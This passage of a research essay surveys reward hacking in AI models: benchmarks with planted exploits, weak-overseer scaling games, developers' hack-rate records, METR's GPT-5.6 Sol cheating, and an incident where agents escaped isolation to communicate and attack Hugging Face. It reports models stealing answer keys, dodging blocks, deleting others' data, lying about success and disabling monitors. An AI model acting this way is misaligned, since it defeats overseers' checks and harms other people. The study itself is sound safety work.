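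Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support the slow growth. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line in $M$ accounted for 57.1 percent. Plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0 percent, so the exact shape is less certain than the general finding that the data have to multiply for the gain to keep growing.

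The theorem assumes that the designer picks the comparisons in advance, without knowing anything about the answers' quality. That assumption doesn't hold when the designer watches what the optimizer does and asks about its latest exploit, as in the reward-repair loop of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Each comparison may be more useful in this case, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

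### Heavier training and harder tasks

The 2022 experiments used small agents and a model in place of people. More recent studies have tested released language models on realistic work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computing jobs, such as searching logs and training a small predictive model, in environments that contained shortcuts. The benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately, so a correct run can also count as cheating.

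Two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training on text allow a nearly controlled comparison. After that initial training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mostly from examples of good answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. R1-Zero also had a slightly higher success rate, 81.2 percent against 77.8 percent.

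As Thaman acknowledges, the two models differ in everything that happened after the initial training, so this comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Skill is also hard to credit for the gap. A difference of three or four points in ability seems too small to explain a hack rate 23 times as high, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful model in the test, used no exploits on the standard tasks. It seems more likely that one model learned a habit in training that the other did not.

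Thaman then tested fixes made by the designer. In one task, an agent had to pull matching identifiers out of a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a leftover index file that already contained the answers and copied them in two steps. When the designer removed the folder containing it, the same model did the task as intended. Hardening the environments with this and similar changes, such as protected files, strict output formats and checks on intermediate steps, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Task success went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference well within chance.

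This is one of the best results for the designer on every criterion except speed. No single hardening measure cut the rate by more than about 42 percent, so the combination mattered. However, the models were tested in the hardened environments without training in them. Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening unless evaluation design develops along with the models.

Low exploit rates also depended on how hard the work was. The benchmark has a harder version of each step, with more data, tighter limits and extra decoys but the same available exploits. The typical honest solution took 23 actions in the harder version, compared with 12 in the standard one. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for o3 went from 11.8 to 19.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from zero to 1.2 percent, a change too small to mean much by itself.

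Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found the same pattern in text games where they had planted exploits, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the rules. Because they had planted the exploits, a program could record every use without a judge. Most models hacked more when they had fewer guesses in the word game Wordle or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Explicit instructions not to hack lowered the rate in all five models tested but did not bring it to zero. Making the exploits harder to reach also lowered it. When models played ten Wordle games in a row and kept their memory between games, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

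Skill had no clear relation to hacking across the 12 models on the full benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3 percent of its games without hacking, the highest share of any model, and hacked in 9.5 percent of its runs. GLM-5.1 won nearly as many without hacking, 56.9 percent, but hacked in 25.9 percent of its runs. Some of these counts may overstate cheating, since a model might open a file for reasons other than cheating.

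Together, the two benchmarks suggest that whether a model solves a task honestly or exploits the metric depends on how much effort each takes. Greater capability reduces both, so it could make exploits more or less common on a fixed task. But as models improve, developers give them longer and harder tasks, so the honest route still takes a lot of effort. A metric that its designers patched to a near-zero hack rate on this year's tasks may therefore fail on next year's, even if nobody has discovered a new exploit.

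### When the overseer is weaker

A designer who can't foresee every exploit may still catch exploits as they happen, often by using an AI system as the overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 10 games in 11. Each model had a general ability rating, taken from a public ranking based on people's votes, and separate ratings for attack and defence in each game.

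From the fitted lines they estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an attacker 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's job | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated oversight success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
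| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive given that a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. These estimates already assume the overseer uses its best strategy, which can mean closing the ability gap in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every stage has to succeed. The estimated success generally fell as the gap in general ability widened.

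Keeping the gap in general ability constant does not settle the matter either. Let $g$ be the overseer's general rating and $\Delta$ the attacker's lead. On the rising part of each line, the overseer's rating in the game is $a_G + m_G g$ and the attacker's is $a_H + m_H(g + \Delta)$, where $a$ is a starting level and $m$ is how much a point of general ability is worth in that game. The difference between them is

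$$(a_G - a_H) + (m_G - m_H)\,g - m_H \Delta.$$

If both sides improve equally, $\Delta$ stays the same and only the middle term changes. Suppose each point of general ability is worth half a point to the overseer and a full point to the attacker. If the two sides started even and both gained 400 points of general ability, the overseer would be 200 points behind and would win 24 percent of the time. If the two rates were swapped, it would win 76 percent of the time. A designer can therefore help the overseer by choosing a form of checking in which overseers benefit more from ability than attackers do.

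The one game that favoured the attacker is close to the problem of cheating on code tests. Its details are less alarming than its slope, because stronger attackers wrote more working backdoors but did not hide them better. All four games are also simplified. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to behave badly, and they extrapolated linearly to predict contests between opponents further apart in capability.

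### Looking for loopholes before a rule takes effect

A designer can also have an AI system attack a metric before anyone has a reason to game it. Benchmark designers can already do this with automated attackers such as BenchJack. A regulator could in principle run a search like SocioHack's on a draft rule, though the model could not have read about the draft's loopholes beforehand, as it may have for the historical regulations in SocioHack. Developers are trying similar searches on their own models. In March 2026, Anthropic described abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of user request that reliably lead a model to break its intended character, so that developers can find these failures before release.

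Such a search has to be large, because an optimizer that later makes many more attempts will probably find the rare exploits the search missed. Even if the designer uses a model as skilled as the optimizer, 1,000 attempts have a 37 percent chance of missing an exploit that turns up on average once in 1,000 attempts. Bringing that chance below 1 percent takes about 5,000 attempts. But the designer needs to find an exploit only once to close it for every later run.

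### AI systems that do the repairing

Several teams have also tried automating the repair. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrains a language model to remove a known safety failure, with little human involvement. The agent reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and did better than methods that did not adapt to their results.

In a larger study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten failures to fix, including deception and sycophancy, and let them propose training methods and data, test them and try again. Anthropic reported that the agents, which ran on its model Claude, fixed all ten without degrading the trained models' other abilities. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect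 one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

The study's best repairs also worked on safety benchmarks that the agents had not seen, in an automated audit that puts a model through long adversarial conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that a repair can carry over to a stronger system, although 4.7 times is small compared with the differences in size that produced the sudden shifts in the traffic experiments.

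Most of the success criteria were public benchmarks, which are themselves proxies. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because people could already measure them. An agent that learns by trial and error whether its repair worked can do little about a failure that nobody has a test for. Christiano raised this difficulty in 2019 about handing repairs to systems that need an easily measured goal.

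### When AI help keeps the gap constant

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment research can keep up when AI models contribute to their own successors. Christiano gave one hopeful answer in his 2022 debate, which is that the same progress improves the designer's helpers. At least three conditions seem necessary for that to keep the capability gap constant.

The helper has to be about as capable as the optimizer on the tasks that matter. If both come from the same generation of models, the helper should usually be able to find the exploits that the optimizer can devise. Even this may not be enough, because in the oversight games equal progress can favour the attacker. Developers may also be unwilling to rely on their newest model to check itself, and if they use an older, more trusted model instead, the designer starts out behind.

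The helper also needs to see the verifier, preferably when the optimizer can't. Having access that the optimizer lacks can make up for some of the helper's missing skill, as it seems to have done on KernelBench. This advantage shrinks during training, because the optimizer can learn about a hidden verifier from its scores, and it disappears if the verifier's code leaks.

Someone also has to judge reliably whether a repair worked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could guarantee that their repair loop would end only because they assumed a judge that never makes mistakes. If another model does the judging, the designer has to know how often it approves failed repairs and how often it rejects successful ones.

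The main objection to relying on AI help is that the helper and the optimizer may share errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of exploits. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of exploits get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10 percent do. Models trained on similar text by similar methods probably fall somewhere in between.

An exploit that neither model can think of can still do harm. Training can reinforce a cheat that the optimizer hits on by accident, and the next, more capable model may think of the exploit itself. The problem is more serious when both models mistake a bad result for a good one. Gao and colleagues describe how a reward model may learn from its examples that longer answers are better, and they had seen optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. A helper with the same preference for length would find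 nothing to repair, and a judge with that preference would approve the long answers.

These studies offer little direct evidence on how much models share such errors. Gao and colleagues warned that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so results may look better when a model stands in for people than they would with real people. Designers can reduce the risk by using helpers from different developers and having people check a sample of the verdicts. They can also plant known exploits, as Roth and colleagues did, and count how many the helper reports, but this only tests for weaknesses that somebody has already imagined.

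## What AI developers' own record of patching shows

AI developers release a new model every few months, and they and outside evaluators keep repairing the tests in between. Because both the models and the tests change, the developers' record is harder to interpret than an experiment, in which researchers can change one and keep the other fixed. But it covers the most capable systems and the fixes that people actually use.

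### Hack rates from o3 to early 2026

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that several leading models were reward hacking. OpenAI's o3 did so heavily on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. A software engineer later repeated part of this work in a one-week course project, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*. On a task about optimizing a training process, a language model judged that o3 hacked in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but a "more situational instruction" reduced the count to three in ten. With so few runs, the true rate after that change could be from about 7 to 65 percent.

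Rewording the instructions is the cheapest kind of patch. It leaves every exploit open and relies on the model to pass them up.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* includes a test of successive models on the same artificial tasks, where a model can hack the score only by causing serious harm and evading oversight. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, hacked fewer than 10 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, hacked more than half, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from that September, was back under 10 percent. Thaman likewise recorded no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the standard tasks of his benchmark. On the artificial tasks, the rate for OpenAI's models also fell, from more than half for o4-mini to under 10 percent for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released at about the same time as GPT-5.1, hacked more than half.

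Hacking rose and then fell within the same family of models, so more capable models do not always hack more. The newer models' low rates may understate how much they hack in real use, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. The researchers behind the artificial tasks suggest that this may have affected their results, and the engineer who retested o3 also found signs that it was aware of being evaluated.

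The improvement did not carry over to every test in 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, collects the year's cases. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, often through elaborate efforts to steal the grading rubric. Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions, and then looked for the answer key online. It recovered and decoded the answers twice and failed in 16 other attempts. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had hacked under 10 percent of the artificial tasks, but the tests are too different to show whether the newer model was more inclined to cheat or only had better opportunities.

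### When cheating decides the measured ability

METR's best-known measure is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and normally counts a run with cheating as a failure.

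In June 2026 this method broke down on GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. Rogero recounts that in one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. R&D World, a trade publication, reports the estimates METR got by treating these runs in different ways.

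| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The way cheating runs are scored can greatly change the result. Suppose a hypothetical model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. Discarding the five cheating runs gives 40 percent, from half as much data. The task is therefore within the model's time horizon under one rule and beyond it under the other two. No rule gives the model's real ability, because nobody knows how many of the five it could have solved honestly. METR did not consider any of its own figures a robust measurement.

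Counting cheating as failure is the strictest rule, but it depends on detecting the cheating. If the evaluators in the example miss two of the five cheats, the success rate rises from 20 to 40 percent, so a model that hides its cheating better also looks more capable. Comparisons between models also depend on how well evaluators detect cheating in each one. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which may have exposed cheating that METR would have missed in other models.

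The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller gap on its cybersecurity evaluations. It counts an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action as cheating if the model takes it to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model the institute tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When testers questioned the models afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often failed to admit it, so evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

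OpenAI reported progress with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. In the company's own tests in realistic browsing and office settings, the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. In the model's safety documentation, OpenAI also stressed the need for ways to audit a model that go beyond reading its written reasoning.

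### Gray Swan's comparison

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published an independent comparison of 20 models. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and filed no report.

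| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures are the strongest evidence in the record that developers can lower the hack rate while making models more capable. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Small differences between scores mean little, however. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, and a model that cheated in one run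 in five of a single scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 percent.

Other tests conflict on whether more capable models hack more. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which measures how readily models exploit the tests that check their code, found the same trend except in Claude models. In SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, more capable models hacked less. Rogero, who collected these findings, calls the evidence mixed. In each of the first two studies, the exceptions all came from a single developer, which suggests that how a company trains its models matters at least as much as how capable they are.

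Rogero is more confident that capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, with more steps and planning. Harm can therefore grow even as the hack rate falls. If an older model cheats in 10 percent of runs and does 1 unit of damage each time, and its successor cheats in 1 percent and does 50 units, the average damage per run rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

### What a test of known openings misses

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to avoid only these particular cheats. But an agent can cheat in the 25 scenarios only in ways that their settings allow. A model that scores near zero rarely cheats in those ways, but it may still cheat in others, especially if finding them requires more skill than the scenarios' designers had.

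Efroni (2026) designed a test for this problem in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. It plants exploits in Terminal Bench tasks, as Roth and colleagues did in their text games, and varies how much information about the exploit the prompt contains. A warning that stops only the exploit it describes is a spot patch. If it also stops exploits it doesn't describe, the model has generalized from the warning, as optimists about patching hope. But the researchers also planted the exploits that a prompt leaves out, so the test's designers already know about them.

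Five runs of each variant are also too few to reveal a rare cheat, but users will still encounter it when they give the model the same kind of work thousands of times a day.

Evidence from real use is scarcer. In August 2026 the research group Transluce examined transcripts of people working with coding agents, looking for agents that lied about succeeding or that weakened the processes monitoring them. It found high rates of both in one collection, and classed nearly 2 percent of the transcripts as severe. The users weren't testing the agents, so the result does not depend on anyone's list of exploits, but the reviewers could still count only what they recognized in a transcript.

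### One benchmark and its replacements

SWE-bench is an example of a metric that people replaced instead of repairing. This benchmark gives a model the description of a problem from a real open-source software project. The model edits the code, and the benchmark runs the project's own tests to check whether the edit works. Some descriptions were too vague and some tests too narrow, so in 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a subset that software engineers had checked.

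In February 2026 OpenAI audited a group of SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that more than half had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and it stopped using the benchmark. Many comparisons now use SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set.

In June 2026, Rogero reports, Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on Pro. The reviewer judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If a model solved 80 problems out of 100 and this share applied, it would have worked out only about 30 by itself. It might have solved some of the others without looking them up, so 30 is a lower bound on its ability. The estimate also depends on the reviewing model's judgment being right.

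The three defects need different repairs.

| Defect | Effect on the score | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty test rejects correct work | Too low for honest solutions | Correct the test |
| The model saw the problem in training | Too high, even if the model does nothing wrong in the test | Use new problems |
| The model exploits the test, for instance by looking up the answer | Too high | Close off the route to the answer |

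A faulty test is the designer's error and would exist even if no model ever cheated, but it can still encourage exploits. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem's description never mentions. An honest programmer would probably fail, while a model that finds the project's official fix would pass. Training on such a problem would reward looking up the fix and penalize honest attempts.

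Each replacement fixed a real fault, but the problems still came from existing software projects, where somebody had usually already solved them. Wang and colleagues found that a patch to Pro's grading substantially reduced attacks by BenchJack, their automated hacker. Better grading does little to stop an agent from retrieving a published solution, because that solution is genuine and passes any correct test. Preventing retrieval requires blocking the agent's access to the published fix or using problems that have no published solution.

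Cutting the agent off can also be difficult. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, blocked certain actions on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, but its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. This is an example from a developer's own records of agents turning to the nearest unblocked strategy, and they didn't need to be much more capable to find it.

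### Changing what the model learns from an exploit

Developers who can't close every loophole can try to change the model instead. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) warns that rewards a model can game may reinforce misaligned behaviour and cause it to generalize in unwanted ways. An exploit left open in training may therefore cause harm far beyond the task that contains it.

Anthropic tested this in November 2025 with coding tasks from its own production training. Its researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to hack such tasks, to make sure it could find them, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The documents alone did not make the model behave worse. But once more than 2 percent of its attempts were successful hacks, its misalignment scores began to rise on all six evaluations. According to Rogero, the model became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage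 safety research. When the researchers penalized hacking in a comparison run on the same tasks, the scores did not rise.

Ordinary safety training with human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations, but the behaviour persisted in more complex tasks. Anyone who had tested the model only by chatting with it would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers had more success with an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. This seems perverse, but the reasoning is roughly as follows:

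1. The task still contains an exploit, and the model still finds it.
2. Because the instruction permits the exploit, the model is doing what people told it to do.
3. Training reinforces the exploit together with obedience to the instruction, instead of reinforcing a habit of cheating against people's wishes.
4. Outside training the permission is absent, so the habit has less reason to appear.

An inoculation prompt reduces the harm from exploits that developers have not yet found, which gives them more time to patch. They can also watch which exploits the model uses and repair those tasks for the next round. But the prompt does not lower the hack rate in training or fix the flawed proxy, so the model may still learn to pass tests rather than write good code.

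Researchers do not understand well why inoculation works, and the method has gaps. Dubiński and colleagues reported in April 2026 that common remedies can appear to work while hiding misalignment that returns in particular contexts. Anthropic's researchers recommended inoculation as one safeguard among several.

The study that compared Claude and GPT models on artificial tasks supports the concern about generalization. After training on examples of reward hacking that did little harm, models hacked more in situations where it was undesirable. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend with size. The training tasks were also artificial and similar in structure. Still, the result suggests that developers should not ignore an exploit just because it looks harmless.

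Penalizing the visible signs of cheating can teach a model to conceal it. In June 2026 the Qwen Team reported that monitoring and penalizing particular patterns of hacking during training reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it. Developers have also held back some training. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's disclosures, describes how Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning and built a reward-seeking version of Claude to study.

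### From the scorer to other people's systems

In most of these cases the damage stayed within a test, but in July 2026 it reached an outside company. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the benchmark's scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers.

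Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system, at first to pass messages and later to gain administrative control, according to Rogero, who draws on a talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the models' access, patched the holes they had used and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack followed soon after.

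The incident also exposes a weakness in hack rates measured on agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on tasks with automatic tests and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated too.

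Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. When Vaid changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

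A low hack rate is therefore less reassuring when many agents share their work. If 50 agents work independently and each has a 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that at least one of them cheats is about 33 percent. If they share their work, the others may then copy the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Vaid's six models may be more prone to this than the best models on Gray Swan's list, and the agents in one of the experiments had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which made cheating more attractive. To contain an exploit in such a network, a developer has to block it and also remove the example from the shared record.

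## How fast exploits are found and closed

OpenAI took more than two months to notice that its agents were exploiting an internal system. Noticing an exploit and closing it are separate steps in the patch cycle, and running an optimizer more often affects each differently.

### A model of notice and repair

Suppose an optimizer runs $N$ times a day, and each run uses a particular exploit with probability $p$. Somebody notices each use with probability $q$, and closing the exploit takes $T$ days after the first notice. On average it takes $1/q$ uses before anyone notices, and then $Np$ more uses occur every day until the repair is in place:

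$$\text{expected uses} \approx \frac{1}{q} + NpT.$$

If an exploit is used 10 times a day, the designer has a 1 in 20 chance of noticing each use, and a repair takes three days, the designer should expect 20 uses before noticing the exploit and 30 more during the repair. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers at a time.

| Situation | Uses per day | Uses before notice | Days to close | Uses after notice | Total |
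|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 3 | 30 | 50 |
| 100 times as many runs | 1,000 | 20 | 3 | 3,000 | 3,020 |
| 100 times as many runs, every use noticed | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 3,000 | 3,001 |
| 100 times as many runs, faster repair | 1,000 | 20 | 0.03 | 30 | 50 |
| Original number of runs, better-hidden exploit | 10 | 2,000 | 3 | 30 | 2,030 |

With more runs, the exploit is noticed earlier. Its twentieth use comes after about 29 minutes instead of two days, which shortens the patch cycle from five days to about three. The number of uses still rises sixtyfold, because nearly all of them happen during the repair. To get back to 50 uses, the designer has to cut the repair from three days to about 43 minutes. Better monitoring hardly helps, since noticing the exploit on its first use would prevent only 19 uses.

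A more capable optimizer causes a different problem if it uses its skill to hide its exploits. In the last row, only one use in 2,000 is noticed, so 2,000 uses would occur even if the repair were instant. Scale therefore mostly increases the need for faster repair, while concealment increases the need for better detection.

A designer who can't write a good fix in 43 minutes can pause all runs until one is ready, but this also stops the honest runs. If the 1,000 daily uses of the exploit occur among 100,000 daily runs, a three-day pause prevents about 3,000 exploited runs and cancels about 297,000 honest ones.

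The model assumes that $p$ stays fixed, but training makes a rewarded exploit more common. If agents use an exploit 10 times a day when it is noticed and that rate doubles daily, they will use it 20, 40 and 80 times over the next three days, for a total of 140 instead of the 30 expected at a constant rate. Copying between agents, as in Vaid's experiments, has a similar effect, because $p$ then depends on how often the exploit has already worked.

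The model also assumes that each use has an independent chance of being noticed. But copies of one system tend to use an exploit in the same way, so a monitor that misses the first use will probably miss the thousandth. The figure of 20 uses before notice is then an average over exploits the monitor catches at once and exploits it never catches.

Finally, $T$ may grow when several exploits turn up together. A team that can close five exploits a week keeps up if four new ones arrive each week. If 20 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 15 a week, and after ten weeks a newly reported exploit waits about 30 weeks to be fixed.

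### Attackers' and defenders' clocks in software

Few people who run metrics publish how long exploits of them stay open, but similar data has been collected in software security for years. The counterpart of an exploit there is a security flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent. When a flaw becomes public, it usually receives an identifier called a CVE. Security researchers measure how soon attackers use the flaw and how soon the people who run the software install a fix.

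Attackers have become faster. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, estimated the average time from the release of a patch to the first attack at 63 days for 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's estimate for 2025 as minus seven days, meaning that attacks on the flaws in Mandiant's data began, on average, a week before a patch existed.

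That figure covers only flaws that attackers did use, and a few that they exploited in secret for months could greatly lower the average. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) instead measures the time from a flaw's publication to when the security company VulnCheck lists it as exploited. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, even though the share of listed flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent. Attackers therefore seem to be getting quicker at using flaws that are already public.

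The number of attacked flaws has grown more slowly than the number disclosed. Monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google data in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google saw attackers use 141 flaws in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. VulnCheck counted far more, 495 in six months, but its trend is similar. Attackers exploited about 200 new flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in each of the previous two years, even though disclosures had risen sharply. Evidence of attacks often surfaces late, so these counts will rise.

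Defenders have become slower at fixing flaws. The best figures come from the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organizations. CyberScoop reports that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the official US list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and that the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so it predates the strongest AI models for finding flaws.

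Organizations slowed down even though they did more patching. They fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025 (an instance is one flaw on one machine), about 30 percent more than the year before, but the number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million, according to the security site Security Point Break (2026). On those figures, the share they fixed fell from about 17 to 12 percent. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) quotes the report's description of this pattern as "a treadmill picking up speed". Abbasi's company supplied over a billion patching records for the report.

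The 43 days apply to flaws listed as already under attack, so attackers could exploit them throughout the repair. Comparing the 43 days with the 80 therefore doesn't show that defenders are ahead.

After a program is fixed, everyone who runs a copy still has to install the fix. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites a study of flaws in software components that companies had taken from others. Half of the flaws were still open after 358 days.

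In response, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) ordered other federal agencies in June 2026 to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer the rest. The most dangerous flaws must be closed within three days, the same repair time as in the model's starting case. The model supports this sort of triage. When repair time is scarce, it should go first to the exploits that do the most damage per day (daily uses times damage per use), and an exploit that nobody uses can wait.

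### Flaws that AI models find, and who fixes them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. It reports the flaws to the maintainers and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first totals, for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gave new ones for 2 November.

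| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even with no new reports. That estimate overstates the problem, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some of those are probably mistaken. Maintainers may also decide that a genuine flaw isn't worth fixing.

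Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a person has to reproduce each finding, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has fixed it yet and write a report. A serious flaw then takes two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* reports that OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. In twelve months, only 43 of a little over 400 reports led to a published flaw. The others took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that something can't be exploited than to confirm that it can.

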